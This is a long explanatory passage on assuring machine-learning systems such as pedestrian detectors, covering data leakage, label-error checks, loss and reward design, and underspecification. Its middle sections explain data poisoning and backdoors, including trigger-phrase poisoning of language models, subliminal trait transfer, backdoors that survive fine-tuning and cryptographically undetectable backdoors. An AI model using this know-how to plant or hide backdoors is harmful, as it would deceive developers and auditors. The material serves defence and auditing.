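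Data can also leak in subtler ways. If engineers fill in missing values using averages from the whole dataset, the training data will contain information from the test data. Medical researchers sometimes put scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets, then claim that the model works on new patients. A model may also use an input that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it.

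Leakage between training and test data usually raises the score, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Suppose a detector finds 91 per cent of pedestrians in new scenes but 99 per cent in near-copies of its training images. If near-copies make up a quarter of the test images, the detector scores 93 per cent overall and just passes a 93 per cent requirement that it should fail.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. They also reworked studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than an older statistical method, and the advantage disappeared once they removed the leakage. By May 2024 their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One radiology review on the list found problems in 16 of 62 papers, and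 another in 39 of 50. These totals cover only fields where someone had looked, and they concern scientific papers rather than products. Product developers often discover leakage by trying a model on a small scale in real use, and a pedestrian detector's trial would take place on the road.

Engineers can search for copied or nearly copied images before they run the test:

1. They reduce each image to a short fingerprint. A simple method shrinks the image to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. This gives 64 yes-or-no values. Alternatively, a neural network can turn the image into a list of numbers that describes its content.
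2. They compare each test image's fingerprint with those of all the training images and list the pairs that differ by less than a chosen amount.
3. People inspect the listed pairs, and the engineers remove the duplicates from one side.
4. The engineers retrain if necessary and test again. A large fall in the score means that the model had been relying on the copies.

A strict threshold misses copies that someone has cropped or mirrored, while a loose one gives reviewers too many pairs that merely look alike. The search also cannot find related images that look different, such as one pedestrian filmed from the front and then from behind. It is therefore safer to assign whole drives, places or patients to one side of the split from the start. Even then, engineers may not know every way their samples are related, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Image fingerprints also cannot detect averages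 shared between the two sides or an input that reveals the answer.

### Asking several people

The most direct check on a label is to have several people produce it independently and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose two labellers judge the same boxes, each answers "pedestrian" for 80 per cent of them, and they agree on 90 per cent. Random answers in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, removes this element of chance:

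κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A score of 1 means the labellers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. A low score for one kind of object, such as people on scooters, suggests that the labelling rule for it needs rewriting. With more labellers, engineers can record how the votes split as a measure of doubt instead of forcing a single label.

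When people relabel data, the quality of the questions they are asked matters as much as the number of people. In their 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people only whether a box contained a pedestrian. This introduced several hundred new errors, and they concluded that cheap relabelling can add more errors than it removes. They got better results by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, especially when they collected extra votes on disputed cases.

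Agreement between people labeling data cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If the instructions define a pedestrian as someone on foot, all 11 people may correctly follow them and reject a wheelchair user, giving a perfect agreement score. The wording or presentation of a question can also bias everyone toward the same answer. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared votes with and without a suggested answer on screen. Showing the suggestion raised that answer's share of the vote by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but had no such effect in KITTI.

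People also vote only on objects that somebody has marked. In the 2026 procedure, a series of people looked at each image and added objects that the previous ones had overlooked. Experts then checked a sample and found that the new KITTI labels still missed about 12 per cent of visible objects.

### Confident learning

Paying five people to check every label is expensive, so Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning to decide which labels to check. It compares each label with a model's prediction and works as follows:

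1. Engineers split the data into parts and train a model on all but one, then use it to predict the labels of the part left out. They repeat this for each part, so that no prediction comes from a model that has already seen that example's label.
2. For each class j, they calculate a threshold t_j, which is the average probability the model gives to class j among the examples labelled j.
3. They count the examples labelled i for which the model's probability of class j is at least t_j. If an example passes the threshold for several classes, it counts only towards the most probable of them.
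4. They scale the counts to match the number of labels in each class. The counts where i and j differ then give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. They send that number of examples to human reviewers, starting with those where the given label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

Suppose the model gives images labelled "pedestrian" an average probability of 0.90 for that class. An image labelled "cyclist" then counts as a likely error if its probability for "pedestrian" is 0.95, but not if it is 0.70. Using a separate threshold for each class stops the method from flagging many labels in a rare class as errors just because the model gives that class lower probabilities.

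About half of the labels flagged across the ten datasets were wrong, so the method greatly reduced the amount of checking needed but did not replace it. It wrongly flagged unusual examples, such as a runway seen from inside a cockpit with the label "airplane".

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. The wheelchair example breaks this assumption, because labellers got nearly all pedestrians right but one recognisable group entirely wrong. A model trained on those labels learns to reproduce the error with high confidence, so the method flags nothing. In its basic form, the method also checks only existing labels, so it cannot detect a missing box.

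### Consistency over time and between sensors

Real objects do not vanish for half a second or double in size, and engineers can use this to find missing boxes in a recorded drive. Kang and colleagues built a program called Fixy to do so. A detector draws its own boxes in every frame. Fixy matches these to the boxes drawn by human labellers in the same frame, and links overlapping boxes in successive frames into tracks, each following one object. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object. To find objects that the labellers missed completely, it discards every track that includes a human box and ranks the rest by how plausible their sizes and speeds are. A steady, truck-sized track with no human label goes near the top of the list for an auditor to examine.

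In one 15-second scene with 24 missing objects, Fixy's top suggestions included 18 of them. Across the Lyft scenes with errors, 69 per cent of its ten highest-ranked suggestions were real errors, compared with 39 per cent for the best of the simpler checks. It also found a motorcycle that both the labellers and an internal audit had missed. The motorcycle was close to the car, but other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

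Automatic checks do less well when researchers measure them against a full relabelling. Penquitt and colleagues found that the checks missed up to 66 per cent of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels, mainly because the underlying detectors never proposed a box in those places. Their 2026 comparison tested three specialised methods on all four datasets, and none beat reviewing the detector's unmatched boxes in order of confidence. On Cityscapes, even that review found only 44 per cent of the errors, and 72 per cent of its suggestions were false alarms. Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. The check described in *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses models trained on both images and text, found 39 faulty labels in KITTI, but the faults the paper describes are all in boxes that already existed, such as a van labelled as a car.

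Comparing labels with physical measurements can expose errors that every labeller makes. Justo Miro and colleagues found the displaced boxes by estimating each vehicle's motion and calculating where its laser points would have been at the reference time. They moved the boxes to fit those points while keeping the vehicle's path physically possible. The corrected boxes contained 18 to 30 per cent more of the adjusted points than the originals. Adding more labellers would not have revealed this error, because they would all have fitted their boxes to the same misleading points.

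A similar comparison could help with the wheelchair users. If a person-sized cluster of laser points moves along a crossing with no box around it, someone should review it, even if the labelling rules don't require a box. The comparison has to use the raw points, because a laser-based detector trained on the same labels would also have learned to ignore wheelchair users. The reviewer also needs to be free to question the rules, because someone who applies the original definition of a pedestrian will look at the wheelchair user and decide that no box is missing.

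## Can a fault be planted in the data or inherited from a pretrained model?

If labellers accidentally leave wheelchair users unlabelled, a test with enough wheelchair users will expose the gap. But someone who plants a fault on purpose can make it appear only under a condition that no tester is likely to try. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Security of artificial intelligence and machine learning essential in aviation*, standards bodies are working on protections against unintentional errors, but machine learning also brings new threats.

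An attacker can plant a fault by altering the training data, which security researchers call data poisoning, or by supplying a pretrained model that already contains it. (A tampered software package offers another way in.)

### How poisoned samples create a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the danger to people who pay someone else to train a network or who start from a downloaded one. An attacker can supply a network that performs as well as the best untampered networks on the user's own training and validation samples but misbehaves on inputs the attacker has chosen. The paper first demonstrates this with a classifier for handwritten digits.

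Suppose a few of the pedestrian images used to train a detector contain an unusual mark and are labelled as having no pedestrian. Training lowers the average loss over all the images. If the network has learned only what pedestrians look like, its predictions for the marked images won't match their labels. Training can then lower the loss further by making the network predict no pedestrian when the mark is present. This exception doesn't raise the loss on the other images because none of them contain the mark.

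The test images don't contain the mark that triggers the backdoor, so the test measures only the detector's ordinary behaviour. A backdoored detector can find 95 per cent of pedestrians in the test, just as a clean one can, and still miss every pedestrian near the mark. Poisoned images in the test set would not expose the backdoor, because their false labels would count those misses as correct.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest datasets the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included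 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

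These experiments covered text models and simple behaviours, so the figure of 250 may not apply to a pedestrian detector. But if the number for images is similarly small and constant, random inspection offers little protection. If 250 images in a million were planted, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing none of them.

### When clean data makes the poison work

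Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) further trained a small handwritten-digit classifier on 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network learned to classify patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but the patch had little effect on the other digits, and the network classified only 9.8 per cent of them as 7.

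Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network classified as 7 rose to 60.5 per cent, while the share of unpatched ones stayed at or below 0.3 per cent. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the share of patched ones to 6.2 per cent, so the quantity of data did not cause the rise.

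Their explanation is that every poisoned 3 has both the shape of a 3 and a patch, so the network can associate the false label 7 with either. Clean 3s rule out the shape, so the network associates the label with the patch and applies it to other digits that have the patch.

A language model showed a larger effect. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of the model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and trained a second copy on them. The second copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model for other users, it answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. They propose a formula for the fraction L of the hidden behaviour that the second copy learns:

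L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task (writing lists) and to the trigger (the name). With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

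L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The formula's constants were chosen to illustrate the effect, so its result being close to 72 per cent isn't independent support for it. The formula also doesn't explain why a different model learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

Engineers often vet data one supplier at a time. They could train a trial model on one supplier's images, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by adding clean images from another supplier. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and their own poisoned data, and the backdoor usually activated only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. In earlier studies that they cite, clean data weakened the poison or made no difference. An engineer therefore cannot predict the effect of a suspicious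 batch from its size or from a trial of that batch alone. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What a pretrained model brings with it

Instead of training a network from scratch, many developers download a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a huge general collection of images or text. They then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. The download is usually a file of weights, and the developer often cannot inspect the original data, much of which may come from public websites that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27 per cent of one common training collection, more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest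 model.

Fine-tuning corrects errors that show up on the developer's own data, so it doesn't directly correct a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that data. The backdoor may still fade as a side effect of changes to the weights. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model that made it switch from English to German almost every time the trigger appeared. When they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

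Earlier findings on whether backdoors persist through later training have been called inconclusive. In one study, backdoors that produced gibberish survived the usual later stages of training, and in another, larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. A developer can't claim that fine-tuning a downloaded model has removed a backdoor, and can't measure whether the backdoor has faded without knowing its trigger.

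Robotics researchers have begun to study this problem in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers commonly build these models on pretrained models that link images and text. *AttackVLA* (2025) presents a backdoor that makes the model carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, which could be more dangerous than a single wrong label. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) concerns backdoors designed to persist after a developer fine-tunes the model. Both papers are about robots, not road vehicles.

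A model can also pass on a fault through the data it generates for another model. The German experiment was a case of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on this data acquires the trait. According to Clarke and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that this happens only if teacher and student start from the same initial weights, as two copies of one base model do.

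This matters to developers who use a large "teacher" model to produce training data for a smaller "student" model. If both come from the same base model, the student may acquire traits that no reviewer could find in the data. Choosing an unrelated base model for the student should prevent this, but the student will still learn any visible mistakes in the teacher's labels. Clarke and colleagues also produced a hidden change of persona without a teacher model, using a published list of archaic bird names, so a rule about base models would not prevent every transfer of this kind.

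### Records, filters and trigger searches

The simplest defences protect data from tampering after someone has approved it. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A digital signature also confirms who issued the file. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) covers securing data throughout development, testing and operation, and recommends encryption among other techniques. An engineer can use these techniques to confirm that the data is exactly what the supplier sent, but not that it was clean to begin with, because a signed file of poisoned images will pass every check.

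Provenance records, which state where each sample came from and who handled it, help more with a dishonest or careless source. If one contributor turns out to be malicious, engineers can find everything that person supplied, remove it and retrain. They should keep these records out of the training inputs. Clarke and colleagues note that a template or tag peculiar to one source could act as a trigger, and suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data, though they have not tested this. For a pretrained model, the developer may have no provenance records for individual samples.

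Filtering, or searching the data for suspicious samples, works best when a poisoned sample looks wrong by itself, such as a clear photograph of a pedestrian labelled as an empty road. Confident learning, which flags labels that differ from a model's predictions, can miss such samples. The checking model has trained on other poisoned images with the same mark, so it may have learned the backdoor and predict the false label. Subliminal learning is even harder to filter out. Clarke and colleagues kept only correctly formatted lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German words.

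Engineers can instead search the trained model for a trigger, for example by looking for a small change that pushes many different images towards the same wrong answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only by poisoning labels cannot make the trigger rule impossible to recover. The argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and supplies m training examples labelled according to this rule.
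2. If the attack succeeds, the finished model responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples.
3. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.
4. If the rule were too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training would have failed as well.

Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

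This defence is weak because it relies on someone supplying the defender with examples. Access to the weights doesn't provide them, and an attacker can make triggers so rare that ordinary testing never finds one. Kaneko notes that in practice, examples come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from analysing incidents, which for a self-driving car could include a fatal crash. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training.

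### Backdoors that no audit can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies these stronger attackers. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company can then sell applicants a slight change to their application, such as a few pounds on the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The paper proves that the company can hide this ability from any auditor with realistic computing power, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

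Their first construction attaches a checker for digital signatures to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, so an auditor without it has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. However, someone who examines the weights might notice the checker, because this construction does not disguise it.

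The second construction survives an examination of the weights. It applies to a simple kind of network in which random numbers fix the first layer and training sets only the output weights w_i:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

Here x is the input, g_i and b_i are the random numbers, and ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of g_i and x. The attacker uses the right data and algorithm, but draws the vectors g_i from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. To detect the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider infeasible.

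| | Signature checker | Hidden pattern in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| What the attacker changes | The finished network | Only the random numbers |
| What the auditor may inspect | The model's answers to chosen inputs | The answers, weights and training data |
| Effect of seeing a triggered input | Does not help anyone create another | Can reveal the key for every input |
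| Can it survive further training? | Yes | Not established |

The last row is partly based on another theorem in the same paper. An attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged. A developer fine-tuning such a network would notice that it never improved, but might not notice if the signature checker were the only part that stayed fixed.

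The proof for random features doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in a modern pedestrian detector, which has many trained layers. But if the proof's cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient audit can find every backdoor in every kind of model.

Researchers challenged the lattice assumption twice in the second half of 2026. In August, Daniel Simon presented what he believed was a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems in general. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records that three other researchers soon proved the algorithm could not work, and that no change to Simon's analysis would fix it.

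On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. One gives a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods on some problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the algorithm is faster only at sizes far beyond those in use, and that Anthropic said the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), reviewers say the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

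The backdoor theorem relies on the hardness of problems about arbitrary lattices, without that extra structure, so the new algorithm does not appear to weaken it. The signature checker does not depend on lattices, because cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It assumes only that such functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version for another simple type of network that relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which the lattice results do not address. All these assumptions remain unproved.

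If inspecting the finished model can't rule out a backdoor, the customer needs evidence about how the supplier trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The customer would also have to provide or verify the random numbers used in training, since a supplier can plant a backdoor through these alone. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The customer also has to know which algorithm to ask for, and many customers hire a supplier for that expertise.

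The customer can also disrupt triggers without finding them. They make several copies of each input, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers, so that a very small change can no longer reverse the result. This works only against triggers smaller than the noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a trigger large enough to survive it.

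## What must be shown about the learning algorithm and its objective?

A detector's behaviour depends on design and training choices as well as data. Two teams with the same labelled images can choose different kinds of model, penalise mistakes differently and stop training at different points, and their detectors will then miss different pedestrians. Each team has to justify its choices by linking them to something the system must do.

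Hawkins and colleagues want developers to justify the type of model, its parameters and the process that produced it, and to record the reasons in a model development log. SCSC adds that familiarity with one type of model is not enough reason to use it. Developers should cite published results for similar tasks, compare several types on their own task, and systematically study the effect of settings such as the number of layers.

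SMIRK's limits show what the links could look like for a pedestrian detector:

| Choice | Requirement it serves | Evidence for the log |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | Find pedestrians in camera images | Published results, and a comparison of several types on the same data |
| Network size | Process ten images a second on the car's chip | Accuracy and running time of smaller and larger networks |
| Loss function | Weigh missed pedestrians and needless braking by the harm they do | Costs from the hazard analysis, and counts of each kind of error |
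| Stopping rule | Work on new images | Loss on the validation data as training proceeds |
| Detection threshold | Miss at most 7 per cent within 50 metres, with at most one false detection per thousand images | Both error rates over a range of thresholds |

These links are much looser than those between a requirement and a line of code. No requirement implies that a network should have 50 layers rather than 40. An experiment can show only that 50 worked best among the numbers the team tried.

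### What a mistake costs

According to Dstl, developers often overlook the link between the requirements and the loss function. It gives the example of a sign reader mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph limit, which is far more dangerous than most other errors.

Suppose the model looks at a dirty sign and gives a probability of 0.3 to "stop" and 0.7 to "50 limit". If both mistakes are equally bad, it should answer "50 limit". Now suppose that missing a stop sign costs 100 and a needless stop costs 1:

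Expected cost of answering "50 limit": 0.3 × 100 = 30

Expected cost of answering "stop": 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

The model should answer "stop", although it thinks "50 limit" more likely. With these costs, "stop" is the better answer whenever its probability p is above

1 / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.01

The figure of 100 needs support from the hazard analysis, because a needless stop on a fast road can also kill. Any ratio above about 2.3 gives the same answer for this sign, but the exact figure matters for signs to which the model gives a "stop" probability of around 1 per cent.

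The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. If 2 per cent of the signs that the model scores at 0.005 are really stop signs, the car will drive past those stop signs. Balancing the training data can also make the probabilities wrong. If half the signs in the training data were stop signs, but only one in 20 signs on the road is, the odds of 0.3 to 0.7 have to be divided by 19, which lowers the probability of "stop" to about 0.02. That is still above the threshold, but by much less than before.

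Developers can put the costs into training instead, by multiplying the loss on every stop sign by 100. With a common loss function, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, a model that fits the data perfectly would then output

100p / (100p + 1 − p)

in place of p. For p = 0.3 this is 0.98, so the model can simply choose the answer with the higher score. The score is no longer a probability, though. An engineer who did not know about the weighting might apply the costs again when setting the threshold, and the car would then stop for any sign with a true probability above 1 in 10,001. The development log should therefore say where the costs enter.

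When a model chooses among more than two answers, its developers need to set a penalty for every kind of confusion. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts patients with retinal disease into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation cases. Its developers varied the threshold for "urgent", plotted the share of urgent cases caught against the share of false alarms, and chose an acceptable point on the curve. They also counted each type of confusion, which showed a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The model labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the eight specialists who judged the same cases did so 20 times.

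### Good scores for bad reasons

Overfitting means that a model has learned its particular training examples instead of the pattern they share. A test on new images normally reveals this, but the test gets weaker each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a detector really finds 92 per cent of pedestrians and the requirement is 93 per cent. On a test set showing 1,000 pedestrians, it has about a 13 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team tries 20 such detectors and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes would be over 90 per cent if their errors were independent. Detectors trained on the same images make similar errors, so the real chance is lower, but testing many detectors still makes a lucky pass more likely.

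Developers can limit overfitting with a stopping rule. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, training ends once the loss has stayed within a small range for ten iterations. If this is the loss on the training data, a flat curve shows only that the model has stopped improving on examples it has already seen. A better rule is to stop when the loss on the validation data begins to rise. Developers can also use regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss for complexity, such as the number of neurons. They tune the settings of both methods on the validation data, so the model can overfit to that data too. This is one reason to keep the final verification data hidden from developers.

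Shortcut learning is harder to catch, because the model has learned a pattern that also holds in the test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was a good predictor, perhaps partly because the doctors knew things about the patient that the photograph did not show. The most accurate model for those photographs therefore has to use the ink, and better training will not remove the fault. In service, the model would see lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

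Developers can test for a suspected shortcut by comparing the model's answers on matched images, such as the same lesion with and without ink. This test only works for shortcuts that someone has already thought of. SCSC recommends measuring at least part of the performance on entirely independent data, such as images from a hospital that does not mark lesions. It also points out that a model can match human accuracy without analysing images as a person would. Developers who need the model to analyse images that way should make it a written requirement.

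### Fifty models with the same score

A shortcut like the ink raises the test score, so every well-trained model is likely to use it. D'Amour and colleagues identified a different problem, underspecification, in which many models with equally good test scores behave differently outside the test. Many models can fit the test, just as many solutions can fit two equations with three unknowns. Some of the models may be sound, but nothing in the training process favours them over the others.

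To look for it, they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which is the number that determines the network's starting weights and other chance choices in training. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, BiT, 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They then tested all the models on photographs with severe artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a collection showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The journal version of the paper appeared in 2022.

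| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

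On pixelated photographs, the ResNet-50 scores varied more than 20 times as much as on the standard test. A model's standard score barely predicted its score on damaged images, so choosing the model with the best standard score would not have helped. Average scores also hid some of the differences between models. Two ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25 per cent of standard images of the same kinds of object.

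The variation is still small compared with the fall in average accuracy. A lucky choice of seed might raise accuracy on pixelated images by a few percentage points, but every ResNet-50 model did badly on them. Underspecification is therefore not the main reason these classifiers fail on damaged images.

The choice of seed matters more when a model is close to acceptable. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed, this time for fine-tuning. The versions performed alike on the standard test but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but variation this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). They also compared two versions' predicted probabilities with how often patients had the disease. The two versions gave nearly identical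 results for familiar cameras but clearly different results for the new one. A decision threshold set by weighing the consequences of each kind of error might therefore suit one version but be unsafe for the other.

Justifying the model type, loss and settings therefore proves only a limited amount, since the same justification applied to all 50 ResNet-50 models. The evidence must be about the particular weights that go into the car. Retraining, even to correct a few labels, produces new weights that need the stress tests again. Developers can train several versions and choose between them using tests of specific requirements, such as detection through a dirty lens. They then need fresh images for the final check, because choosing the best of several versions favours those that scored well by chance.

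### When a reward replaces the labels

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies correct answers. The model, called a policy, receives a description of the current situation (the state) and chooses an action. A formula then gives it a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total over an episode, such as one drive:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step and T is the number of steps. Most training happens in a simulator, because the learner makes many mistakes and would crash a real car too often. The draft aviation standards leave out reinforcement learning, although engineers have already flown controllers trained with it.

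In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the reward formulas in published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely. One check compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine formulas for which they could calculate both total rewards, seven gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

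Designers can easily write such a formula by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway, it scores 5 − 3 = 2 points, which is more than the 0 it scores by staying parked.

A larger penalty corrects the order, but the formula may still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. In the example, let C be the penalty and p the probability of a successful trip. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

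10p + (1 − p)(5 − C) = 0

With C = 100, this gives 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Including the 5 kilometres driven before the crash, the car covers 100 kilometres per crash. In this simple scheme, the penalty in points always equals the number of kilometres per crash that the formula allows, so a designer who wants no more than one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

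Even under the strictest of the nine published formulas, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. The nine include one from work on a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant. One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a system that loses a million points per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

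Many designers also reward behaviour that they expect to help, instead of the outcome they want. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, they did this by, for example, rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. The lane-change penalty discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A badly designed progress reward can also teach a policy to drive in circles. If the car gains points for approaching its destination and loses none for moving away, it can keep gaining points by approaching and retreating forever. Designers can avoid this by making the reward at each step equal to the reduction in distance to the destination, D_{t−1} − D_t. The sum over a trip is then the starting distance minus the final distance, so the car gains nothing by driving in a full circle.

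All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved well. This can overfit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, much as repeated testing overfits a model to a test set. When a policy does something undesirable during a drive, a designer can compare the total reward for that drive with the total for the same drive with the bad behaviour edited out. If the original drive scores higher, the reward formula is at fault.

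### Simulators, unexplored states and mistaken goals

Even a correct reward can produce a bad policy if training exploits flaws in the simulator. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that jerky movements can be the best strategy under idealised flight dynamics, but they strain a real drone's rotors and make it harder to control. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) describes a smoother reward for real flights than for simulated ones, because the original reward encouraged the policy to correct small tracking errors aggressively.

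Some problems in flight have causes other than the simulator. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a policy swung the rudder back and forth heavily in flight, as it had done in simulation. The aircraft also had trouble keeping a moving target in its camera's view, so either the policy or the vision system could have caused a failed interception. To separate the two, the researchers had the aircraft pursue a virtual target, which it intercepted.

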